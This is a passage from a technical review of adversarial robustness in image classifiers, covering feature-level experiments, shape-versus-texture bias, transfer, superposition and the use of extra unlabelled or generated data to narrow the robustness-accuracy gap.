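The experiments are strong evidence that, on familiar data, standard networks rely on fragile patterns that carry real information about the label. They do not show that a robust network must lose that information, or how much accuracy it would lose as a result. Training on the original CIFAR-10 pictures gives 95.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the non-robust set and 85.4% for the robust set. But altering the pictures itself reduces accuracy, and the robust set still contains fragile features. Even perfectly separated sets would not measure the lost accuracy, because each would show only how well one kind of feature works alone.

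Suppose a task has two equally common classes. A visible clue appears in 80% of the pictures and a fragile one in 60%, and each always indicates the correct class when present. A classifier guesses when the clue it uses is absent. If it uses only the visible clue, it is right on 80% of the pictures plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90% in total. If it uses only the fragile clue, it is right on 80%.

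If the fragile clue appears only in pictures that also contain the visible one, a standard classifier that uses both clues is right 90% of the time, and so is a robust classifier that ignores the fragile clue. If the fragile clue instead appears in every picture that lacks the visible one and in half of the others, the standard classifier is always right, while the robust one is still right 90% of the time. In both cases, training on the visible clue alone gives 90% accuracy and training on the fragile clue alone gives 80%, so an experiment that trains on each clue separately cannot show whether robustness lowers accuracy by ten points or not at all.

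Even a ten-point loss of accuracy might not be intrinsic to robustness, since a larger network or one trained on more data could learn other robust features. The robust dataset would not contain them, because Ilyas and colleagues built it from what one adversarially trained network had learned from 50,000 images.

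## Inspecting trained models: how standard and robust models differ

Altered datasets show only indirectly what a network has learned. Researchers have also examined trained networks directly, usually by changing a picture and measuring how the network responds. These tests show clear differences between standard and robust models, and some offer evidence about why robust models lose accuracy.

### Gradients and large attacks

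One test computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displays it as an image. The strongest values mark the pixels that affect the loss most. Tsipras and colleagues only clipped and rescaled the values before displaying them. The images looked like noise for standard networks but followed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones.

A linear classifier shows why the gradients of standard and robust models might differ. Its gradient is its list of weights multiplied by a single number, so an image of the gradient shows the weights. In the worked example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the standard classifier's gradient would cover all the weak features, while the robust classifier's would be nonzero only at the strong one.

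Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduced the noise in the gradients by averaging them over 100 copies of each picture, each with different random noise added. The standard networks' gradient images were still scattered, while the robust networks' gradient images still traced outlines, even on pictures whose texture had almost disappeared.

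In a related test, Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient much further, using PGD to find the picture with the highest loss within a budget far above the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 and attacked with 4.7. On Restricted ImageNet, the budgets were 1 and 40. The attacked pictures for standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those for robust networks often looked like members of another class. This result also makes it less likely that the robust networks only seemed robust because their gradients were useless to an attacker.

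Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory, and gradients that look meaningful to people do not prove that a network is robust. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but not how large a change an attacker needs to flip the answer. Suppose the weights of a linear classifier form a clear outline of a digit, their absolute values add up to 100, and the score for a typical picture is 1 above the point where the answer flips. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower that score by 3.1, which is more than enough to flip the answer.

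In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) found that people could interpret the gradient images of even untrained networks, whose weights are random, under almost every method they tried. They attribute this to the design of convolutional networks, in which each unit receives input from a small neighbourhood of pixels. Gradient images are therefore more useful for comparing networks of the same design than for judging one network alone.

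### Reconstructing a picture from its features

Ilyas and colleagues built their robust set by changing one picture until its activations in a network matched those of another. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the same procedure to examine the networks themselves. They took 10,000 steps of gradient descent from a source picture towards the activations of a target picture, with practically no limit on the size of the change. In a standard ResNet-50, the activations ended up matching almost exactly, but the picture often still looked like the source. Two pictures that look nothing alike can therefore have nearly identical activations in a standard network. In a robust ResNet-50, the changed picture came to look like the target, even when they started from random noise or when the target belonged to a class absent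 from the training data.

Adversarial training covered only changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 3. When Engstrom and colleagues capped the length of the change, the robust network's activations did not come close to the target's until the cap was far above 3, while the standard network's came close without the picture moving far from the source. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network's features well beyond the range of the attacks it trained on.

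Researchers also altered pictures to raise one activation at a time, to see what pattern it responds to. In the robust network, this added recognisable patterns such as stripes, and a given activation produced the same pattern whatever the starting picture. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. Constraints that favour natural-looking pictures can produce clearer images from standard networks, but it is then hard to tell how much of the result comes from the constraints.

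The robust network had more recognisable features but was less accurate. It classified 92.4% of Restricted ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 98.0% for the standard network. On the full ImageNet, the figures were 57.9% and 76.1%.

### Larger patterns, and shape over texture

Several experiments suggest that fine texture is one of the faint patterns that standard networks use. Itazuri and colleagues applied two filters to ImageNet pictures. A Gaussian blur, which softens all edges equally, lowered the accuracy of standard and robust networks by similar amounts. A median filter removes fine detail but keeps strong edges, and after enough passes, the robust networks became more accurate than the standard ones.

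*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a more direct test, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It reports that people call a cat with the skin of an elephant a cat, while standard networks call it an elephant. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen gave 1,200 such pictures to standard and robust versions of three networks. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 25% matched the shape for the standard networks and 67% for the robust ones.

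They then removed shape or texture from ordinary pictures. Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them destroys the shape but keeps most of the texture. Restyling a picture, reducing it to pure black and white, or filling in its silhouette does the opposite. To allow for the robust networks' lower accuracy, they used only pictures that both versions of a network had classified correctly before the change. The ResNet-50 results were:

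| Pictures | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues: answers that follow shape | 22.2% | 70.4% |
| Shuffled squares: accuracy | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Restyled textures: accuracy | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| Black and white: accuracy | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes: accuracy | 4.0% | 22.3% |
| Fifteen common distortions: accuracy | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The other two designs gave mostly similar results, although the robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on restyled pictures (12.5% against 13.7%). The last row shows that relying on shape does not protect a network against every kind of change. On common distortions such as added noise, the robust ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet did worse than their standard versions, and only the robust AlexNet did better. The gains that Mouton and colleagues found on altered medical images may therefore not carry over to everyday photographs.

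A preference for shape might simply be a side effect of lower accuracy. Zhang and Zhu checked this by stopping the training of a standard network early, so that its accuracy was close to that of the robust networks. They tested all the networks on restyled versions of the Tiny-ImageNet pictures that each had originally classified correctly:

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
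| Standard | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, stopped early | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget of 1 level | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels | 61.9% | 20.5% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels | 54.4% | 18.8% |

Low accuracy alone did not make the standard network less dependent on texture. The table also shows that the loss of accuracy does not grow in step with the change in features. Training against changes of one level produced most of the improvement on restyled pictures and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Training against changes of eight levels lowered accuracy by 17.6 points and produced almost no further improvement. Much of the accuracy lost at eight levels must therefore come from something other than the move away from texture.

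Chen and colleagues found that the difference inside the networks is more complicated than a switch from texture to shape. They labelled each channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern across the picture) by comparing where it responds with regions people had marked as, say, "dog", "striped" or "red". The robust GoogLeNet had 34% more texture channels and about twice as many colour channels as the standard one, but 20% fewer channels for whole objects. When they switched off texture channels one at a time, the networks also stopped giving some shape-based answers. A robust network seems to recognise shapes by combining simple, general-purpose patterns.

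Adversarial training made AlexNet's filters smoother, reducing their average roughness from 110 to 64, and the filters in the first layer blocked random noise that passed through the standard ones. The channels also became more specialised, each responding to about 22 of the labelled concepts on average, compared with 26 in the standard model. Chen and colleagues infer that a robust network needs more neurons to do the same work as a complex standard one.

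### Whether robust features serve other tasks better

Engineers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a new task with fewer images. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and robust networks as starting points for 12 such tasks. In one version, they kept the network's features fixed and trained only a new linear classifier on top, and in the other, they retrained all the weights. They chose the best training budget for each task with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another.

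| New task | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | All weights retrained: standard | All weights retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

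With fixed features, the robust networks scored higher on all 12 tasks even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Some of the differences were too small to be reliable. The features that adversarial training discards are therefore partly specific to the original task.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 account for much of the advantage. On the other ten tasks, the average gain was 2.7 points with fixed features and 0.5 points with full retraining. Enlarging CIFAR's small pictures to ImageNet's size spreads each pixel over many and leaves no fine detail, which suits a network trained to ignore it. The best training budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were 3 and 1 in ℓ2 norm, while most other tasks did best with budgets about ten times smaller. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other tasks' pictures to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again, those tasks behaved almost exactly like CIFAR.

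Other experiments support these findings. Salman and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Utrera and colleagues reached similar conclusions about transfer. Itazuri and colleagues had compared pairs of pretrained networks on ten datasets. Two robust networks tended to do best on low-resolution pictures, and two standard ones on high-resolution pictures.

A preference for shape does not fully explain the benefit, because robust networks also transferred better than networks that had learned to rely on shape by training on restyled pictures. Accuracy also matters. Among six designs trained with the same budget of 3, those that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues measured only standard accuracy on the new tasks, so their results do not show whether the adapted networks were also robust.

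### How crowded features interfere

These tests don't show how a change too faint to see can determine a network's answer. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The activations of a layer with 20 units form a point in a 20-dimensional space, and researchers often model each feature as a direction in that space. At most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, so if the layer represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others.

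Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ its strength. When later layers read off feature j, they get

aⱼ + sum over the other features of aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap, and the sum is the interference. Suppose feature j overlaps with 1,000 others, by +0.05 with half of them and −0.05 with the rest. In an ordinary picture, perhaps ten of these are active at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel, leaving interference of about 0.16, which the network can remove by ignoring weak signals. But an attacker can raise every feature with a positive overlap and lower every one with a negative overlap, each by 0.02. The interference is then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, as strong as if feature j were present at strength 1. Goodfellow and his co-authors described the same build-up over pixels instead of features.

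*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea in small artificial networks. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their toy network compresses 100 input features x into 20 hidden units h and then tries to reconstruct them:

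h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a negative offset b lets the network suppress weak interference. Superposition is useful when features are rarely active, because they then seldom interfere, so experimenters can control superposition by changing how often each feature is active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying the probability that each feature was active from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network with changes to its input that were 10% as long as an average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

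They then intervened in the other direction by training the same networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given level of feature activity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. In the pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

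### Superposition in real networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure indirectly how many features a layer packs together. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from only a few of them. This should be harder the more features the layer packs together. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

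Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary picture activated 126 entries on average and a PGD attack activated 351, but a weaker one-step attack activated only 128.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than lower superposition for why the robust networks were easier to reconstruct. The simpler patterns that Chen and colleagues found in robust networks are another possible explanation, since a dictionary might capture smooth, specialised responses more easily whether or not they overlap less. The ResNet18 experiments also tested only one direction, because Gorton and Lewis could change robustness and observe the proxy for superposition, but had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe robustness.

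Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, partly filled this gap by training networks with too few hidden units to keep their features separate. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for each of k classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this information through fewer than k hidden units, so the features overlap. If they didn't, an attacker who wants to change the network's answer from class 2 to class 6 would gain only by changing the evidence for those two classes. Because of the overlap, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the choice, and the formula for the best attack predicts how much to change the evidence for each class.

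The attacks PGD found were close to the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. The formula holds for any linear network, so the match mainly confirms that attackers exploit whatever overlap the weights contain. Stevinson and colleagues then inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and found attacks with the same structure on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets. They conclude that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable.

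Their results also suggest how superposition could produce both kinds of adversarial example found in the experiments on data. In the artificial task, attacks on one network fooled another 98% of the time when the two had arranged their features alike, and 5% of the time when the arrangements differed. An attack that exploits interference specific to one network would look like a "bug" in the sense of Crawford and colleagues, while an attack that exploits shared interference would transfer to the other networks that have it.

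### Why robust training drops features

Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) proposed that the network stops representing non-robust features and so has fewer features to pack in. Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The 30 strong features stand for robust features, and the 70 weak ones for non-robust features.

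At all four levels of feature activity that Elimadi tested, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 weak features and no others. At two of those levels, the standard network kept all 100 features. The split was this clean partly because of the sizes chosen for the features and the attack. The attack was 10% as long as an average input, or roughly five to eight times as large as an active weak feature, so the attacker could easily create or erase one. An active strong feature was several times larger than the attack.

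Adversarial training also dropped extra features when all 100 were equally strong. No feature was more fragile than another at the start, so crowding is the likelier reason they were dropped. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy network is far from a real classifier. The network reconstructs its inputs and has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only "small enough to overwrite", not "predictive of the class but fragile".

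### What crowding implies for the accuracy cost

Superposition lets a small network behave like a much larger one. If a network has to use less superposition to become robust, it can represent fewer features and will probably be less accurate. Gorton and Lewis describe this trade-off as "fundamental and unavoidable". That may be true of a network of fixed size, but the trade-off is not intrinsic to the task. A larger network has more dimensions and could represent the same features with less overlap, so it should lose less accuracy (a later section covers experiments on model size).

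More hidden units cannot help with a feature that an attacker can reverse in the picture itself, because a larger network receives the same reversed pattern. This is why the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to classifiers of any size. Elimadi's experiment does not show whether the network dropped weak features because they were easy to overwrite or because it lacked room, since they also had to compete for 20 hidden units. Repeating it with 100 hidden units, enough for every feature to have its own, would show how many of the 70 the network drops for lack of room.

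Evidence from networks of different sizes fits the idea that room matters, but contradicts the simpler claim that robustness always reduces superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly a layer's activity is spread over the dictionary. If pᵢ is entry i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

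F = exp( −sum of pᵢ · ln pᵢ )

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models where the true amount of superposition was known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features on simple tasks with ample capacity, while making the networks more robust, but reduced the number on harder tasks or in smaller networks. They found this pattern in several designs, including ResNet-18, and on datasets from MNIST to CIFAR-10. Apparently, a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some. This supports the prediction that larger networks should lose less accuracy, but only indirectly, because counting features does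 not measure how much each one contributes to accuracy.

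## Experiments that add unlabelled or generated data

If robust models lose accuracy because they have too few training images, adding more should shrink the loss. Researchers have tested this with subsets of standard datasets, images from the web and images from generative models. Well-chosen extra data usually reduce the accuracy loss, but they have not eliminated it at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

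### Two trends that seem to conflict

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, with attack budgets in the ℓ2 norm. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two datasets. This benefit faded as the subsets grew, and the robust networks eventually became less accurate than the standard ones. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, reported an apparently opposite trend on CIFAR-10. With ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, the standard networks' lead in accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

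The two groups tested different ranges of sample size. Raghunathan and her co-authors plotted results for 1,250 to 50,000 pictures. They left out subsets of fewer than 1,000 because the networks were then only 20% to 50% accurate, but they mention that with about 100 pictures the robust network can be slightly more accurate than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, the gap seems to start slightly below zero, rise, and fall again well before the full 50,000 pictures. The gap in the theory section's Gaussian model also widened before it closed.

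The groups' measurements also agree fairly well where they overlap. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 on the full CIFAR-10 training set, Tsipras and colleagues measured a 2.6-point loss in standard accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* reports a 1.9-point loss, but its training gave equal weight to attacked and unaltered images. When Tsipras and colleagues mixed the two kinds equally, their loss fell to 2.1 points.

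On MNIST, the disagreement has another cause. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the robust network of Tsipras and colleagues scored 97.4% on unaltered digits, compared with 99.3% for the standard one. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this drop to adversarial training that had not converged. When they used a different rule to choose the random starting weights, the robust network reached about the same robust accuracy as before (91%, compared with 89.9%) with no loss of standard accuracy. Its advantage over the standard network was largest with small training subsets and disappeared as both approached the same low error. Raghunathan and colleagues did not repeat Tsipras and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments, in which standard accuracy fell by 1.5 points at the largest budget.

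Raghunathan and colleagues use their staircase example to explain why robust training can either help or hurt. If the true function is flat, forcing the model to give the same output around each training point averages out noise in the targets, and robust training does better than standard training at every sample size. Robust training on the more complicated staircase function from the theory section did worse than standard training with 40 examples but better with 25,000. By analogy, robust functions may be simple for handwritten digits and complicated for photographs.

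The two groups still disagree about what would happen beyond 50,000 pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate their curves and conclude that the gap on CIFAR-10 should close. The curves are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover perturbation budgets only up to half the usual 8/255 and show the gap in percentage points, which can shrink simply because both networks improve. At 2/255, the robust network made about 36% more errors than the standard one. If that ratio held at every sample size, the gap would fall from 14 points when the standard network is wrong on 40% of pictures to 1.9 points when it is wrong on 5.4%, and would reach zero only if the standard network made no errors.

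### Half a million extra pictures

CIFAR-10 has no further labelled pictures, so Carmon and colleagues took unlabelled ones from 80 Million Tiny Images. The creators of that collection typed keywords into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of the collection, but most of the collection's images show things outside CIFAR-10's classes.

To find suitable pictures, they trained a network to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else, which they represented with a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from others 93.8% of the time. They removed near-duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which left about 66 million candidates. For each of the ten classes, they then kept the 50,000 pictures that the network assigned to it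 most confidently. Many of the pictures labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal, but they estimate that 90% to 95% of the 500,000 pictures were relevant.

A standard network with 96.0% accuracy then supplied the pseudo-labels for robust self-training. All the networks were Wide ResNets, a version of the ResNet with more channels in each layer. The table also includes a result from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, which used the same extra pictures. The last column compares each network with a standard one trained on the same pictures. The standard networks scored 96.0% without the extra pictures and 96.4% with them.

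| Training on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Extra pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 11.1 points |
| Self-training with the TRADES loss | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% | 6.7 points |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% | 4.6 points |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% | None |

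With the TRADES loss, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.1 points and standard accuracy by 4.8. The standard network gained only 0.4 points from the same images, as one would expect if a shortage of data caused part of the accuracy loss in robust networks. The published TRADES network was slightly larger than the others. When Carmon and colleagues repeated TRADES with their own design, it reached 84.5% standard accuracy and 54.1% robust accuracy, which makes the benefit of the extra images a little larger.

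The effect of extra pictures is harder to isolate for adversarial training. Without them, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard accuracy, 45.8% robust accuracy and a gap of 7.9 points. The self-trained version cut the gap to 4.6 points, but it trained on unaltered pictures as well as attacked ones. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues at 8/255, mixing the two without new data raised standard accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The extra pictures must therefore account for the self-trained version's rise in robust accuracy, but the mixing may account for some of its rise in standard accuracy.

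Carmon and colleagues found that without the extra pictures, robust accuracy on test pictures began to fall late in training while standard accuracy kept rising, a sign that the network was memorising how to resist attacks on particular pictures. Adding the extra pictures prevented this decline. Altering the existing pictures more aggressively was a poor substitute. Their baseline, trained for the full length without stopping early, had a robust accuracy of 47.5%. Covering a random square in each picture raised this to 51.2%, and AutoAugment, a set of stronger alterations, left it at 47.4%. AutoAugment does help standard networks, and earlier work had used it to reach 97.4% standard accuracy with the same design. The best TRADES result in the table is 7.7 points lower.

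The extra pictures also helped networks whose robustness can be proven. These networks classify many noisy copies of each picture and take the most common answer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the extra pictures raised proven robust accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and standard accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. The proof covers every permitted change, apart from a small chance of sampling error, so a stronger attack cannot undo this gain. But the noise greatly reduced standard accuracy, which remained 15.7 points below that of the standard self-trained network.

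### Smaller budgets and rotations

At small budgets, self-training removed the loss altogether in one comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* tested a smaller Wide ResNet whose standard version scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10:

| ℓ∞ budget | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to the standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Adversarial | 94.2% | 85.6% | 0.5 points |
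| 1/255 | Robust self-training | 95.6% | 88.7% | 1.0 point ahead |
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 92.7% | 77.9% | 1.9 points |
| 2/255 | Robust self-training | 95.2% | 83.5% | 0.5 points ahead |

The standard network in this table was trained without the 500,000 extra pictures. If adding them raised its accuracy by 0.4 points, as it did for Carmon and colleagues' larger network, the robust network would still be about half a point ahead at 1/255 and about level at 2/255. Any loss of accuracy from robust training at these perturbation sizes is therefore small, but the experiment does not show that it is zero.

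The same paper found that self-training helped most when labelled pictures were scarce, and that at a small budget it beat standard training at every sample size tested. This comparison favours self-training even more, because a network trained on 5,000 labelled pictures was compared with one that also had 500,000 unlabelled pictures, which Carmon and colleagues had selected using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

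Some kinds of robustness do not reduce standard accuracy, even without extra data. The paper also reports results for networks trained to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. For each picture, training used the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift. Standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Self-training raised these figures to 95.8% and 75.1%. Objects in photographs appear at slightly different angles and positions, so learning to ignore such changes also helps on ordinary pictures, whereas ignoring faint pixel patterns that predict the label brings no comparable benefit.

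### How much the labels matter

Carmon and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, to compare pseudo-labels with true ones. SVHN has a core training set of about 73,000 pictures and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. They trained networks on the core set alone, on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra pictures, and on both sets with true labels. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget was 4/255.

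| Training pictures | Standard network | Robust network: standard accuracy | Robust network: robust accuracy | Gap in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core set | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% | 1.9 points |
| Both sets, pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% | None |
| Both sets, true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 0.7 points |

Nearly all the benefit for robustness came from the images rather than their labels. True labels added only 0.4 percentage points to the robust network's accuracy, both with and without an attack, and less than one point in the corresponding experiments with provable robustness.

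True labels helped the standard network more than the robust one, raising its accuracy by 1.1 points and leaving a gap of 0.7 points between the two. The gap vanished with pseudo-labels partly because mistakes in those labels limited the standard network's accuracy. A robust network that matches a self-trained standard network may therefore still be less accurate than the best standard network that could be trained on the same images.

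In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently reached the same conclusion. They kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and treated 32,000 others as unlabelled. Their method combines pseudo-labels with a TRADES-like penalty for predictions that change under attack. It gave 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 55.5% with all the labels and 32.5% with only the 4,000 labelled pictures.

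They then deliberately made the pseudo-labels less accurate by training the network that supplied them on fewer pictures. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about 23% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled pictures. In standard training with the same kinds of mistakes, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. Their explanation is that a wrongly labelled picture can still teach a network to give the same answer for all slightly altered versions of it, though not which answer is right. Unlabelled data are thus better suited to raising robust accuracy than to closing the last part of the gap in standard accuracy.

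### How the results held up under stronger attacks

Uesato and colleagues also used images from 80 Million Tiny Images in their main experiments. They measured each network's robustness with a 20-step gradient attack and with MultiTargeted, a stronger attack. The gaps in the last column are relative to the 96% accuracy they give for a standard network on CIFAR-10. These gaps don't account for any accuracy a standard network might gain from the extra images.

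| Network | Extra pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted | Gap in standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers | None | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 11.1 points |
| 34 layers | 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% | 10.0 points |
| 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 10.2 points |
| 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% | 17.7 points |
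| 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.5% | 63.7% | 56.3% | 9.5 points |

The 200,000 extra pictures seemed to add 5.1 points of robust accuracy to the 34-layer network under the weaker attack, but only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted. The 106-layer network gained 3.7 points, so extra data may do little for a network too small to fit them. Consistent with this, Uesato and colleagues saw low robust accuracy even on the training pictures. The next section covers experiments that enlarge the network and the dataset together.

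Carmon and colleagues' result depended less on the choice of attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published networks, the robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' network fell from 62.5% to 59.5% and that of TRADES fell from 55.4% to 53.1%, so the advantage over TRADES shrank from 7.1 to 6.4 points. Uesato and colleagues' 106-layer network fell from 56.3% under MultiTargeted to 56.0% under AutoAttack. The gaps in standard accuracy stay the same because standard accuracy is measured without an attack.

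### Pictures that do not fit the task

Uesato and colleagues' 34-layer network did worse on every measure with 500,000 extra pictures than with 200,000. With 500,000, its standard accuracy was 6.6 points below that of TRADES trained without extra pictures. Uesato and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of pictures that did not belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 pictures from the same collection, but gained almost five points of standard accuracy. The way each group selected pictures may explain much of the difference. Uesato and colleagues chose pictures by keyword and then ranked them with a network trained only on CIFAR-10 classes, while Carmon and colleagues trained theirs to recognise irrelevant pictures too. The groups also used different losses and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

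A test by Carmon and colleagues supports the importance of selecting relevant pictures. They replaced part of their 500,000 pictures with random ones from the collection and retrained a small network. The gain in robust accuracy was negligible when all the pictures were random, noticeable when half were relevant, and close to its full size when 80% were relevant.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examines how far the unlabelled data may differ from the labelled data. It extends the Gaussian model to unlabelled data whose two classes have different centres from the labelled ones. It measures the mismatch as the distance between corresponding centres, divided by the distance between the two unlabelled centres. If the mismatch is small enough (the limit is at most a quarter), self-training with enough unlabelled inputs still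 brings the robust error down to 1%. If it is a half or more, in some cases the resulting classifier is wrong at least 49% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A mismatch of a half can put the centre of the unlabelled "cats" midway between the centres of the true cats and dogs.

On photographs, moderately mismatched data gave part of the benefit. Deng and colleagues collected 500,000 pictures in a few hours by searching the web for words related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 put only 68% of them in the class that matched their search term. Adding these pictures gave a robust accuracy of 58.8% under PGD at 8/255, about halfway between TRADES without extra data and Carmon and colleagues' result with the same network design. On SVHN, the gain in robust accuracy shrank as Deng and colleagues added more random noise to the extra pictures.

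Carmon and colleagues found that adding 100,000 pictures improved robust accuracy about half as much as adding 500,000. If that trend continued, gaining another seven points would take a very large number of pictures, and they did not expect to find many more relevant ones in the collection. They warn against relying on the trend, because they had not tuned the training for each amount of data, and their network with 40,000 extra pictures did worse than the baseline.

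### Pictures made by a generator

A generative model can supply as many images as researchers want, all resembling the originals. In *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images alone and used it to generate about 100 million more. Their largest network reached 88.7% standard accuracy and 66.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model and 50 million generated images, and reached 93.3% standard accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy.

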